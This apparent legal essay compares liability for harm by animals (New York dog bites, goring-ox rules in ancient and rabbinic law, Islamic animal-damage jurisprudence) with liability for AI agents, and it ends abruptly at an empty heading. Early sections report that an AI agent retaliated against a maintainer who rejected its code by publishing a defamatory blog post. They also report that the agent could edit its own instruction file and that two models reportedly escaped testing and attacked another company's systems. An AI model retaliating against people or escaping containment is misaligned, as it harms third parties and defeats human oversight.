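# Liability for Harm by Animals as a Model for Liability for AI Systems

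## The basic ideas of liability, and why animals are compared with AI

Liability for animals is the part of private law that determines who pays when an animal injures someone other than its keeper or damages that person's property. Rules on this subject are among the oldest surviving laws, beginning with those on goring oxen in the ancient Near East, and courts still decide such cases today. In recent years, lawyers have looked to these rules for guidance on harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

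A New York case shows an older form of the problem. In December 2018 Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, was handing a parcel to Stephen Goodfellow at the home he shared with his wife, Michelle, when the couple's dog slipped past him, lunged at her neck and bit her shoulder. She needed several operations and has permanent scars. Stephen testified that he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. Two other postal workers swore that it used to snarl and slam itself against the windows when they delivered, so loudly that anyone at home would have noticed. The lower courts dismissed Flanders's claim. In April 2025 the state's highest court revived it in *Flanders v. Goodfellow*, in an opinion by Judge Halligan, and sent the case back without finding the Goodfellows liable.

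The newer form appeared in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language, rejected a code change from an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series on the affair, includes an explanation that the agent's operator later gave anonymously. The operator said they had set the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, usually answered its messages with lines like "you respond, dont ask me", and neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was published. Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator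 ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. Part of his evidence is the agent's activity log, which shows 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack eight hours in. That makes it unlikely that a human was doing the work, though a one-line instruction could still have prompted the attack.

### What a claimant has to show

*Strict Liability in the Principles of European Tort Law* (Oertel, 2024) explains that in principle the victim bears the loss and can pass it on only where the law provides a specific ground for doing so. Someone bringing a civil claim, which seeks compensation and is separate from a criminal prosecution, must therefore establish harm, causation and a reason why this particular defendant should pay.

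A physical injury such as a torn shoulder clearly counts as harm. Courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, such as missed revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress. Damage to reputation is covered by defamation, but the primer classes defamation as an intentional tort, which makes it hard to apply to an operator who denies having intended anything. The claimant must normally also prove causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that the link between them is direct enough for liability to be fair.

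Legal systems differ most in their grounds for making the defendant pay. The Principles of European Tort Law, model rules drafted by a group of scholars, list three in particular: the defendant was at fault, carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, or used a helper who caused the damage while doing the job. Harm by a family dog fits none of these well. The owner may have done nothing wrong, keeping a dog is too common to count as abnormally dangerous, and a dog is not an employee. The law therefore needs special rules for animals.

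Most of those rules use one of two standards. One is negligence, under which a defendant is liable only if the claimant shows that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. For example, a motorist who looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian is negligent. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant's own abilities, and they can set a high standard. In 1971 Lord Denning held an English novice driver to the standard of a skilled, experienced driver, and Oertel cites the case to show how little room for excuse English courts leave drivers.

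Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, although some defences may remain. For example, under the international conventions on nuclear accidents, the operator of a power station pays for the damage from a nuclear incident even if it ran the plant faultlessly. The most common justification Oertel finds for such rules is that some activities occasionally cause damage however careful people are, and whoever creates the danger should answer for it. Lawmakers also argue that the person who benefits from a danger should carry its risks and can insure against them more easily, and that victims often cannot get the evidence they need to prove fault.

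Strict liability does not cover every harm an animal causes. In New York, an owner who knows that a dog bites is strictly liable for harm that results from that tendency. A visitor who trips over the same dog while it sleeps on the stairs has to show that someone was careless. From 2006 until the Flanders ruling, New York's courts refused, with some exceptions, to hear such negligence claims against the owners of domestic animals. One reason Halligan gave for ending this refusal was that it left owners with little reason to learn their animals' tendencies. A claimant in New York may now plead negligence, strict liability or both.

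Two further ideas decide many cases under either standard. The first is foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm. A farmer who neglects a fence beside a road should expect a cow to wander through it and a driver to hit the cow, which is roughly what happened in an earlier New York case. By contrast, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, doubt that anyone could call it a design flaw if a self-driving car's software had no warning that one particular stretch of road was unusually slippery. What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. After two OpenAI models broke out during testing and attacked another company's systems in July 2026, the law professor Ryan Calo said that later defendants would find it harder to claim nobody could have anticipated such a thing (*When rogue AI launches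 a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, carried by eNCA, 2026).

Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law attributes to someone who ought to have found out. The Goodfellows said they did not know their dog was aggressive. If it threw itself at the windows at nearly every delivery, a jury may decide that they should have known, and the law will then treat them as if they had. Growling, snapping or baring teeth can be enough to raise the issue, even without an earlier bite. Constructive knowledge concerns a fact about one animal, whereas foreseeability concerns what a sensible person would expect in general, for instance that a large strange dog may bite. In New York, an injured person who proves constructive knowledge does not have to prove carelessness.

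### Three families of law

The word "civil" also names a family of legal systems, and the animal rules come mostly from that family and two others.

Common law began in medieval England, where Henry II relied on travelling judges instead of written codes. Common law judges reason from earlier decisions, so a single precedent can settle a case. The Federal Judicial Center's *Legal Traditions* classifies the United Kingdom and its former colonies, including the United States, as common law countries.

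Civil law descends from Roman law, which the emperor Justinian ordered his jurists to compile in the sixth century. A civil-law judge starts from the legal code, then consults legal scholars' writing on it, and gives much less weight to earlier judgments. Most of Europe, Central America and South America follows this tradition.

The Federal Judicial Center's *Islamic Law* identifies the two textual sources of Islamic law as the Qur'an and the Sunnah, the sayings and conduct of the Prophet Muhammad. Islamic law rests mainly on these sources and on the work of the scholars who interpret them. Most Muslim-majority countries now combine parts of it with civil or common law. In Egypt, for example, the Hanafi school of Islamic jurisprudence guides personal status law for Muslims, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Islamic Legal Systems*. A classical jurist's ruling on a kicking mule may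 therefore well differ from the rule a modern court applies in the same country.

### Three questions about any animal

People who make rules about animals in every tradition have had to decide what kind of animal did the harm, who controlled it, and what that person knew. They consider these questions in different orders and give them very different weight.

Liability can depend heavily on the kind of animal. If a legal system treats tigers as dangerous by nature, it doesn't matter whether a particular tiger had hurt anyone before. A sheepdog's own record matters much more, and lawyers call an individual animal's tendency to do a particular kind of harm its dangerous propensity. New York's courts use the term "vicious propensity", which they apply to any behaviour that puts others at risk, even if it is friendly.

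The law holds an animal's keeper liable, meaning the person who controls the animal, whether or not they own it. In New York, a veterinary clinic can be liable in negligence for harm done by an animal in its care, because the state's highest court thought vets unusually well placed to anticipate aggression and guard against it. Although the clinic did not own the animal, its control and expertise both counted towards liability.

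In some legal systems, liability depends almost entirely on one question. French courts hold the person who has custody of an object (*garde*, the power to use, direct and control it) strictly liable for the harm it causes, even if the object is neither dangerous nor defective. Oertel's examples from the cases include ladders, toys, bowling balls and carpets. New York's strict liability for dogs depends instead on knowledge. If the Goodfellows neither knew nor should have known of any dangerous propensity in their dog, Flanders can sue only for negligence.

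### Models, agents and what evaluations measure

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, not from rules written line by line. Its makers cannot predict its behaviour just by reading the code, so they have to observe it, much as a trainer observes a dog. A model that only answers questions does little by itself, but it becomes the core of an AI agent when someone gives it a goal and connects it to a web browser, an email account or a payment card. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law at Harvard, treats direct effect on the world as the most important part of the definition of an agent, since a system that can affect the world can also harm it.

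The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to work in a product or task. One company may do both. In the matplotlib affair, different parties filled the two roles. The deployer was the operator, who ran the agent on OpenClaw, a freely available framework, and switched between models from several developers, none of which could see everything the agent was doing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, that American law remains uncertain on whether the company that built the model or the business that used it is to blame for an agent's conduct.

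An evaluation is a structured test of a model, before or after release. It can measure capability, which is what the model can do if it tries or is asked, or disposition, which is what it tends to do in given circumstances. Any large dog can bite a postal carrier, so we learn little about the Goodfellows' dog from knowing that it can. Almost any current language model can likewise write a damaging article about a named person, but whether it will do so unasked, because that person turned down its code, depends on its disposition. To find out, a tester has to put the model in that sort of situation and record what it does.

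An agent's circumstances include the instructions its deployer supplies. The matplotlib agent worked from a file describing its character, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. Shambaugh thought the file was remarkably tame and saw none of the usual tricks for defeating a model's safeguards. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines were added. So a developer could test a model carefully and find nothing wrong, yet an agent built on it could still behave badly under instructions the developer never saw.

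### The reason for the comparison

The law of compensation developed around people who can weigh the risk of being sued. Guerra and colleagues point out that machines now make decisions that people used to make, but the threat of liability cannot deter a machine, which has no money or freedom to lose. When a machine's behaviour changes through learning, it may also be hard to find anyone with enough control over it to blame, a problem known as the "responsibility gap". Dogs and oxen raised the problem of deterrence long ago. They act on their own and a victim cannot sue them, but usually someone fed and housed them and could have tied them up.

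An employer is normally liable for an employee's act only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent cannot commit one, so this rule does not directly cover it, even though it may seem more like an employee than an animal because it takes instructions and does useful work. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted by eNCA, notes that OpenAI would be liable if one of its human staff had broken into another company's systems, but that the law treats the same act by an AI agent very differently. Dogs cannot commit legal wrongs either, so lawmakers made their keepers directly liable, and scholars who propose animal rules for AI want to take the same approach.

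The person behind an AI agent may be hard to find. Weinstock uses the matplotlib agent as his example of one with no owner. An operator has since come forward, but Shambaugh still has no name to put on a claim. A developer also differs from the keeper of a dog because it made the model and may have evaluated it before anyone outside the company could use it. It can therefore know a good deal about how the model tends to behave, and have written records of it.

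Legislators are already choosing between the two standards. Among the American proposals that Stanciuc describes, a Senate bill would apply a negligence rule, holding developers liable if they don't take reasonable steps to restrict their models' hacking capabilities. A draft House bill would apply strict liability, holding developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. The animal cases suggest a position between these, in which strict liability depends on what the defendant knew. The main question is whether that position suits AI. If a developer learns from its own evaluations that a model has a dangerous disposition, and the model later harms a stranger in that way, should the developer have to pay however careful it was, like the owner of a dog known to bite?

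## The ox known to gore in ancient and Jewish law

Nearly four thousand years ago, Mesopotamian law already tied an owner's liability to what he knew of his animal's habits. In *The Laws of Eshnunna*, Yaron (1988) reads sections 54 and 55 of the laws of Eshnunna, a kingdom east of the Tigris, as a single rule with three conditions: the ox was a gorer, the authorities of the city ward had told its owner so, and he failed to guard it. If the ox then killed a man, the owner owed 40 shekels of silver, or two-thirds of a mina. If it killed a slave, he owed 15 shekels. The payment for a man's death was not especially high, since the same laws set 40 shekels for cutting off a man's finger and 60 for destroying an eye.

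Hammurabi of Babylon, who conquered Eshnunna, issued his own laws around 1750 BCE. Under section 250, the owner of an ox that gores a man to death in the street owes nothing if the animal has no record of goring. Under sections 251 and 252, an owner who has been warned that his ox gores, and has neither dehorned it nor tied it up, owes half a mina (30 shekels) if it kills a free man and a third of a mina (20 shekels) if it kills a slave.

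The penalties in Exodus 21:28–32 are much heavier. The community must stone an ox that kills a man or woman, and nobody may eat its meat, but the owner goes free. If the ox already had a habit of goring and the owner was warned but did not confine it, he too must die, though he can save his life by paying a ransom. If the ox gores a slave, the owner pays the slave's master 30 shekels.

An owner therefore becomes personally liable only once he has been warned. Under Hammurabi's laws the warning raises his debt from nothing to 30 shekels, and in Exodus it exposes him to a possible death sentence. The same comparison isn't possible for Eshnunna, because no rule survives there for an ox that kills a person without any history of goring. Yaron stresses that the owner's knowledge had to be formal. In Eshnunna it came from the ward authorities, which suggests that the rule did not cover an owner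 who had seen his ox gore but had heard nothing from officials.

The texts leave open whether a warned owner could escape liability by proving that he had taken reasonable precautions. Yaron thinks he probably could not, because the official warning made him answerable for whatever happened next. Haase, another scholar of these laws, preferred the opposite view. The rabbis later argued over the same point at length.

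### From a shared loss to half damages

Under section 53 of the Eshnunna laws, when one ox killed another, the two owners split the price of the living ox and the carcass of the dead one, whether or not the living ox's owner knew that it gored. Exodus 21:35 has the same rule in almost the same words. Yaron's *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws* (1966) contrasts this rule with the approach of a Roman jurist, who asked which animal had attacked first. Yaron attributes the match between Eshnunna and Exodus to a legal practice common to the ancient Near East, although scholars disagree about how the rule reached the biblical text.

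Yaron saw that the rule could work badly when the animals differed in value. If each ox was worth 200 and the carcass is worth 100, the owners split the 300 that remains and get 150 each, so they share the loss of 100 equally. But if the goring ox was worth only 40, the owners divide 140 and get 70 each, which leaves the goring ox's owner 30 better off than before.

Exodus 21:36 adds a second rule, for an ox known to gore. An owner who did not guard such an ox must fully replace the animal it killed, and he keeps the carcass. The rabbis built their scheme on these two verses. The main texts are the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE; the Talmud, which records later rabbis' discussions of the Mishnah; and the *Mishneh Torah*, Maimonides' twelfth-century code. The Mishnah's tractate Bava Kamma deals with damage.

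The rabbis distinguished an unwarned ox (*tam*), which has no proven habit of goring, from a warned ox (*mu'ad*), whose owner has been formally warned of the habit. The owner of an unwarned ox pays for half the damage, and the victim can collect only from the value of the ox that gored. The owner of a warned ox pays for all the damage out of his own property.

Maimonides calculates what the owner of a goring ox owes in *Mishneh Torah, Damages to Property*, which Sefaria publishes in an annotated translation. In his example, an ox kills another worth 200 zuz (silver coins) and the carcass is worth 100, so the loss is 100. If the ox that gored was warned, its owner pays 100. If it was unwarned, he pays 50, but only out of the value of that ox. If it is worth only 30, the victim gets 30 and has no claim to the rest. If the carcass loses value before the trial, the victim bears that loss, since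 he could have sold it. If it gains value, the two sides share the gain. For example, if the carcass is worth 120 by the trial, the owner of a warned ox pays 90 and the owner of an unwarned one pays 45.

The same fractions apply when an ox injures a person, but the owner does not have to pay for medical treatment, lost work, pain or humiliation. A human attacker would have to pay for all of these.

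Shimoni's *Lesser Degree of Precaution (55b)* describes a Talmudic dispute over why the owner of an unwarned ox should pay half. Rav Pappa regarded the payment as compensation. He thought that ordinary oxen could not be trusted not to gore, so the owner in principle owed everything, but the Torah let him off half because his ox had no record. Rav Huna, son of Rav Yehoshua, thought that ordinary oxen could be trusted, so the owner in principle owed nothing, and the half payment was a penalty to make people look after their cattle. Maimonides adopted the penalty view. Under that view, an owner who admits that his unwarned ox did the damage pays nothing if no witnesses can prove it, because in Jewish law a person does not become liable for a penalty by confessing.

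### How an ox becomes warned

*Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 4* records two tests for whether an ox is known to gore. Rabbi Yehuda required witnesses to testify that the ox had gored on three different days. Rabbi Meir required only three gorings, even if they all happened on the same day. Maimonides followed Rabbi Yehuda, so an ox that gores a hundred times in one day is still unwarned. According to the translator's notes in *Establishing Mu'ad Status*, which covers Maimonides's chapter on warnings, something may have disturbed the animal that day, so its behaviour may not be typical.

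For an ox to gain warned status, two acceptable witnesses must testify to the gorings, and the court must warn the owner in person. If the owner is a child, mentally incompetent or overseas, the court appoints a guardian and warns him instead. The court must consist of three judges who hold a traditional form of ordination that has since died out, so no court can give an ox warned status today.

Maimonides left some cases undecided, such as whether an ox counts as warned when three pairs of witnesses come forward on one day to describe gorings on three earlier days. In that case the owner pays half the damage, but if the victim has already seized property worth the full damage, the court lets him keep it.

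### One kind of victim, one kind of day

A warning covers only the pattern the witnesses proved. In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 2*, an ox may be warned for other oxen but not for other species, for people but not for animals, or for small animals but not for large ones. Its owner pays full damages for a victim of the kind it is known to gore and half for any other. Attacks on different species can count together, so an ox that gores an ox on one day, a donkey on the next and a camel on the third is warned for all three.

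A warning can also be limited to certain times. If an ox is warned for Sabbaths only, its owner pays full damages for a goring on the Sabbath and half damages for one on a weekday. Rashi, the medieval French commentator, suggested that an ox might gore only on the Sabbath because it does no work that day and feels its master's yoke less. Other commentators cited the Jerusalem Talmud's explanation that people wear different clothes on the Sabbath and the ox takes them for strangers.

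Maimonides defined very precisely what an ox is warned for. If an ox gores other oxen on the first, third and fifth days, and meets oxen on the second, fourth and sixth without goring them, it is warned for alternate days. If it gores three times after hearing a ram's horn, it is warned for the sound of the horn. Bulls trained to fight each other are not warned for goring each other, and a court does not put one to death for killing a person, because the law in Exodus applies to an ox that gores and not to one that someone has incited.

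These rules treat a warned ox as dangerous only for the behavior and in the circumstances that witnesses have established. If an ox is known to gore only on the Sabbath, its owner has the same liability on a Tuesday as the owner of an ordinary ox.

### How an ox loses the status

An ox can also lose its warned status. Rabbi Yehuda thought three days without goring were enough. Rabbi Meir required that children stroke the ox and play with it without being gored. Maimonides followed Rabbi Yehuda on how an ox becomes warned, but Rabbi Meir on how it stops being warned. This makes the status hard both to acquire and to lose, since an ox that merely stays quiet for a few days remains warned. For an ox warned only for Sabbaths, the text in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 37* requires three Sabbaths without an attack, while Maimonides required children to play with it on a Sabbath.

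If the owner sells a warned ox or gives it away, it becomes unwarned again, even though the animal hasn't changed. Maimonides made no exception for a buyer who knows its history, so the next victim recovers only half the damages. The ox's status probably resets because the warning is given in court to a particular owner about a particular ox. Lending the ox or leaving it with a watchman doesn't affect its status, because the owner is the same.

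The rabbis disagreed about whether an ox warned under a guardian stays warned when the owner grows up or regains his faculties and takes it back. In Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 40a*, Rabbi Ya'akov held that it becomes unwarned, while Rabbi Yehuda held that it stays warned. Maimonides sided with Rabbi Yehuda, because the ox had belonged to the same person throughout.

### The ox that was properly guarded

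Maimonides ruled on cases where an owner had tied up his ox or locked the gate in the normal way, but it still got out and gored. The owner of an unwarned ox pays half the damages, while the owner of a warned ox, one known to be dangerous, pays nothing.

In this puzzle, "properly guarded" means basic guarding, such as a door that can withstand an ordinary wind. The rabbis distinguished this from superior guarding, which Rabbenu Asher, a medieval authority, described as a door that can withstand an unusual wind. On the usual reading, an owner who provides superior guarding owes nothing for either kind of ox. One commentator on Maimonides, the *Maggid Mishneh*, thought that the owner of an unwarned ox owed half the damages even then, but Shimoni finds this very hard to accept.

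Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma Daf 45b* describes the debate behind the ruling. Rabbi Meir required superior guarding for both warned and unwarned oxen, so he held the owner liable for either. Rabbi Yehuda held the owner liable only for an unwarned ox, and Rabbi Eliezer ben Ya'akov for neither. A different Rabbi Eliezer said the only adequate guard was a knife, meaning the owner should slaughter the ox. Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 46a* connects his view with a verse in Deuteronomy against bringing blood upon one's house.

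Rabbi Yehuda based his argument on the wording of Exodus. He assumed that people normally give their oxen basic guarding. Since the owner of an unwarned ox has to pay anyway, basic guarding cannot excuse him. The verse about the warned ox mentions guarding again, and under a rabbinic rule of interpretation, one expansion on top of another narrows the requirement, so basic guarding is enough for the warned ox. Rabbi Meir assumed instead that people normally leave oxen unguarded, and he took the second mention as raising the standard. Because the word for goring appears in both passages, he applied the higher standard to both animals.

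A later rabbi, Rav Adda bar Ahava, tried to soften Rabbi Yehuda's result by saying that he meant to excuse only the extra half of the damages that comes with the warning. The owner of a warned ox would still owe the half that any owner owes. Rabbenu Asher took this view because he saw no reason to treat a known gorer more leniently than an ordinary ox. The table shows what each opinion means for a loss of 100 after basic guarding, if the ox that gored is worth at least 50.

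| Opinion | Unwarned ox | Warned ox |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbi Meir | 50 | 100 |
| Rabbi Yehuda, as Maimonides applied his view | 50 | 0 |
| Rabbi Yehuda, as Rav Adda bar Ahava read him | 50 | 50 |
| Rabbi Eliezer ben Ya'akov | 0 | 0 |

Maimonides' version has an odd result when an ox is warned for its right horn only. If the owner provided basic guarding, he pays half the damages whichever horn the ox uses, because the ox is still unwarned in one respect.

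In Maimonides' account, an owner who has been warned that his ox gores is not liable if he took ordinary care, unlike the New York owner of a dog known to bite. If he did not take ordinary care, he owes full damages with no cap. His liability therefore looks more like negligence. An unwarned owner's liability is closer to strict liability, because he owes half the damages even if he took ordinary care.

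Several commentators have tried to explain this. The Meiri, a medieval scholar, suggested that people know about a warned ox and ought to keep away from it. Shimoni objects that neighbours should not have to plan for a dangerous animal breaking out, and it does seem strange for an owner to benefit from his ox's bad reputation. He suggests instead that the two payments have different grounds. The owner of a warned ox has a duty to guard it, and if he does so he has done nothing wrong. The owner of an unwarned ox pays a penalty simply because the ox is his, so only an accident he could not have prevented excuses him. This fits well with Maimonides' view of half damages as a penalty. Shimoni admits that his explanation doesn't show why the penalty should disappear when the ox becomes warned.

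The sixteenth-century scholar known as the Maharshal gave a more practical answer. He argued that most people will guard an ox that has gored three times very closely even without a penalty, and that a pious man will not keep it at all. The owner of an ox with no record has no such worry, so he needs the penalty to make him guard it.

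## Animal damage in Islamic law

Under Islamic law, the owner of an ox with no record of goring usually pays nothing for the damage it does, whereas Jewish law makes the owner pay half. The Islamic rule comes from a hadith, a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, which appears in the two collections that Sunni Muslims trust most, those of al-Bukhari and Muslim. The House of Islam's *Mishkat al-Masabih* translates it as "No retaliation is payable for a wound caused by a dumb animal", and also mentions a mine and a well. The Arabic text describes the wound as *jubar*, of no account.

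The hadith's references to the mine and the well suggest a narrower meaning than the literal one, under which a man could injure people by riding his horse through a crowd and owe nothing. A note in the edition from The House of Islam explains that someone who digs a well where he has a right to dig is not liable for a person who falls in, and that the animal in the hadith is one that nobody was in charge of at the time. On this reading, the Prophet was speaking of accidents to which no person contributed, so the hadith does not protect someone who was riding the horse or had turned it loose in a market.

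Islamic jurisprudence (*fiqh*) gives animals no legal personality, as Scolart explains in *The Legal Status of Animals in Islamic Law* (2026), so its rules about animals apply to people. When an animal causes a loss, either a person who had some part in it must compensate the victim, or the victim bears the loss. The obligation to compensate is called *daman*, and most of the law on animals concerns what a person must have done to incur it.

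The answers differ between schools of jurisprudence. The four Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. The Zahiri school, which kept to the plain wording of the texts, survives mainly in the books of Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century scholar from Muslim Spain. Iranian law draws on the Imami school of Shi'i Islam.

### Direct and indirect harm

Muslim jurists distinguish between destroying a thing and causing its destruction. The Majalla, a civil code based on Hanafi doctrine that the Ottoman Empire issued in stages from 1869, illustrates the difference with a hanging lamp (*Ottoman Majalla*, online English text). Someone who cuts the cord destroys the cord directly and the lamp indirectly, because the lamp breaks only when it falls.

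A person who destroys something directly must pay even if he meant no harm and was not careless. The *Ottoman Civil Code*, in a translation based on the work of C. A. Hooper, gives the examples of a man who slips, falls on someone else's goods and destroys them, and a man who destroys another's goods thinking they are his own. A person who causes harm indirectly pays only if his act was wrongful, which jurists call transgression (*ta'addi*). For example, a man who digs a well in the public road without permission must pay for an animal that falls in, but he owes nothing if the well is on his own land. If a second person then deliberately destroys the property, the second person pays instead.

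Liability for direct harm is therefore strict. Liability for indirect harm is closer to negligence, but it does not always require carelessness. A man who digs in the road without permission has transgressed even if he digs carefully.

Animals fit this scheme awkwardly because a cow, unlike a falling lamp, moves of its own accord, but it is not a person who can take over the liability. Jurists therefore look at how close the human is to the animal. They treat an animal under a rider much like a tool in his hand, so the rider is considered to have trampled whatever the horse tramples. The owner of an unattended animal is at most an indirect cause, and he pays only if he has transgressed, for instance by leaving it where he had no right to.

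### Crops by day and by night

The best-known exception to the hadith concerns grazing. A she-camel belonging to al-Bara' ibn 'Azib, a companion of the Prophet, got into a garden and damaged it. The Prophet ruled that people must guard their property by day, and that livestock owners must pay for damage their animals do at night. Shindi's comparison of the schools, *Islamic Rules that Govern Animals' Crime* (2007), reports that the Malikis, the Hanbalis and most Shafi'is follow this ruling.

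They also cite Qur'an 21:78–79, in which David and Solomon judge a case about sheep that strayed into a field. Arabic lexicographers say that the verb for the straying, *nafasha*, applies only to animals that graze at night without a shepherd.

The practical reason for the rule is custom. Herders let their animals out by day and pen them at night, while growers watch their fields by day and sleep at night. Whoever neglects his watch bears the loss, so a herder who shut the gate properly owes nothing if the wall collapses and the animals get out without his knowledge. Some Hanbalis add that if a stranger opens the gate, the stranger pays for the crops. The herder pays for night damage because animals loose at night usually mean that he failed to pen them, so his liability isn't strict.

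When an owner is liable, the Malikis make him pay for all the damage, even if it is worth several times more than the animals. Ibn al-Qasim, an early Maliki, reasoned that the owner himself was at fault because he had not tied the animals up. Al-Layth ibn Sa'd, an early Egyptian jurist, held owners liable by day as well as by night, but only for the value of the damage or of the animals, whichever was less. Jewish law has a similar cap for an unwarned ox.

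The Hanafis rejected the distinction between day and night, holding that the owner of a stray animal owes nothing for crops it damages unless he sent or drove it into the field. Al-Jassas, a tenth-century Hanafi, argued that the judgments of David and Solomon are no longer binding. David had awarded the whole flock to the owner of the field and Solomon had awarded him its young and its wool, and no Muslim jurist would order either today. His opponents could answer that only the form of payment had lapsed, while the duty to pay remained. Al-Jassas replied that the dumb-beast hadith, which everyone accepts and which makes no exception for night, had removed the duty too. He also pointed out that no other ground of liability depends on whether it is day or night. He thought the she-camel's owner might have sent her into the garden himself.

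Al-Shafi'i, founder of the Shafi'i school, accepted the report about the camel because he knew its transmitters, and he read the dumb-beast hadith as a general statement with a narrower meaning. Al-Qurtubi, a thirteenth-century Maliki, argued that neither could be shown to repeal the other, because a ruling can only repeal an earlier one and nobody knows which of these came first. He also saw no conflict between them, reasoning that nobody would have found it contradictory if the Prophet had said in a single sentence that a wound caused by a beast carries no liability except when the beast damages crops at night.

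Al-Qurtubi's argument is stronger. The point about sunset is also weaker than it looks, because the majority treat the hour only as a sign of whose turn it was to keep watch.

Ibn Hazm reached the same result as the Hanafis for a different reason. He dismissed the report about the camel because its chain of transmitters has a gap, so he held that a negligent owner owed the grower no compensation. But to deter neglect, he wanted the owner whipped and jailed, and if the owner went on neglecting the animal, the authorities were to sell or slaughter it.

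Some later Shafi'is adapted the rule to local terrain. Where the only grazing is along the edges of irrigated fields, the herder has to watch his animals by day as well. Where gardens have walls, a grower who leaves his gate open at night has no claim. Al-Mas'udi, another Shafi'i, made liability depend on local custom, and Shindi agrees. Most farmers today have other work and can't spend the day in their fields, and much former pasture is now planted with crops, so he thinks herders could be liable day and night where these conditions hold.

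The night rule covers only crops. If an unattended animal injures a person or breaks something, most jurists hold the owner not liable at any hour, reasoning that animals are naturally drawn to crops but not to other property. Shafi'i jurists disagreed about an animal that wanders off and swallows a jewel. Some applied the night rule. Others held the animal's owner liable by day too, because a grower knows that animals eat crops and has to guard against it, whereas a jewel's owner doesn't expect to have to guard it from animals. This second view excuses the victim for not guarding against an unforeseeable harm, although unforeseeability normally excuses the defendant.

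### Riders, leaders and drivers

The time of day no longer matters once someone is controlling the animal. All four Sunni schools hold a rider liable for whatever the animal tramples, and treat a person leading it from the front or driving it from behind in the same way. Ownership is irrelevant, and a Shafi'i text that Shindi quotes applies the rule to people who have hired, borrowed or stolen the animal, or are looking after it for someone else. If the animal accidentally kills a person, the rider's kin group (*'aqila*) pays the blood money, but the rider pays for damaged property himself.

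Jurists also asked which parts of an animal the person riding or leading it could control. In a Shi'i report in Thaqalayn's *Chapter on What is Obligatory When an Animal Strikes a Person*, someone asks Ja'far al-Sadiq, the sixth Shi'i imam, about a man whose mount strikes a passer-by with its hind leg. He answers that the man is liable for harm done by the forelegs but not the hind legs, because the hind legs are behind him when he rides, while a man leading an animal can place its forelegs where he likes.

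The Hanafis, Malikis and Hanbalis reached much the same rule. A rider pays for harm the animal causes by treading with any foot, but not for a backward kick unless he provoked it by jerking the reins or hitting the animal. They rely partly on a hadith that "the hind leg is of no account". This is weak evidence because, as the tenth-century hadith critic al-Daraqutni noted, only one transmitter included those words and more reliable transmitters left them out.

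The Shafi'is make the rider pay for kicks as well, because the whole animal is under his control. Shindi prefers their view. He accepts that a rider cannot stop a kick once it has started, but thinks that anyone who takes an animal among other people should have trained it.

The majority and the Shafi'is disagree about when the rider's control matters. The majority considers what he could do at the moment of the kick, while the Shafi'is also hold him responsible for his earlier decision to bring the animal out. The Shafi'is were divided over a horse that bolts. Under one view, the rider owes nothing, as if the horse had escaped. Under the other, he is liable in any event, because a rider without a whip was careless and a rider whose whip made no difference should have trained the horse better.

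Several people may share control of one animal. When two people ride, the Hanbalis hold the front rider liable because he has the reins, unless he is a child or ill and the rear rider is steering. In the preferred Shafi'i view, both riders are liable. If one person leads the animal and another drives it, the Shafi'is and Hanbalis make them share the loss. If one leads and another rides, the Hanafis usually hold the rider liable because he is the more direct cause of the harm. Anyone who pricks or startles the animal is liable instead of the rider and has no claim if the animal kicks him.

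Ibn Hazm disagreed with nearly all of this. He held riders liable only for what they had made their animals do, so a rider owed nothing for a bite or kick he had not urged on.

Jurists have since extended the discussion to motor vehicles. *The Liability of Non-Human Acts (Al-'Ajma' Jubar)* (2024) examines when a car can count as a dumb beast, and some Muslim scholars have begun to ask the same question about AI.

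### Animals known to be vicious

An owner who knows that his animal is dangerous loses most of the protection of the hadith. According to the Hanbalis, a man who keeps a vicious dog must pay for the people and animals it bites and the clothes it tears, by day or by night. Shindi explains that they consider him negligent for keeping such a dog at all. He is liable to guests but not to trespassers.

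The Hanbalis limited this liability to harm that results from the dangerous propensity. If the vicious dog laps from someone's bowl or urinates on his belongings, its owner owes nothing, because any dog might do that. The rabbis limited the status of a warned ox in a similar way.

The Shafi'is require the owner of a vicious dog, or of a cat that eats people's pigeons, to tie it up, and hold him liable for the damage if he lets it loose. They disagree about a dog or cat with no such record, since people do not normally tie those up. A host who warned his guest that the dog was vicious owes nothing if it bites him, but the school is divided over a host who kept quiet. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya held that a man who asks another to hold an animal known to attack is liable for the injury if he did not mention its habit.

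An owner's liability can therefore depend on whether he disclosed the danger. Among the Malikis, it can also depend on whether he was warned. Once people have complained to him that his animal raids crops, he must pay for the damage it does by day and by night, and must either keep it in or sell it in a place without crops. Some Malikis hold him liable even without a complaint, because the animal's habit is well known. Ibn Hazm was consistent and excused even the owner of a biting dog.

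### The Ottoman code

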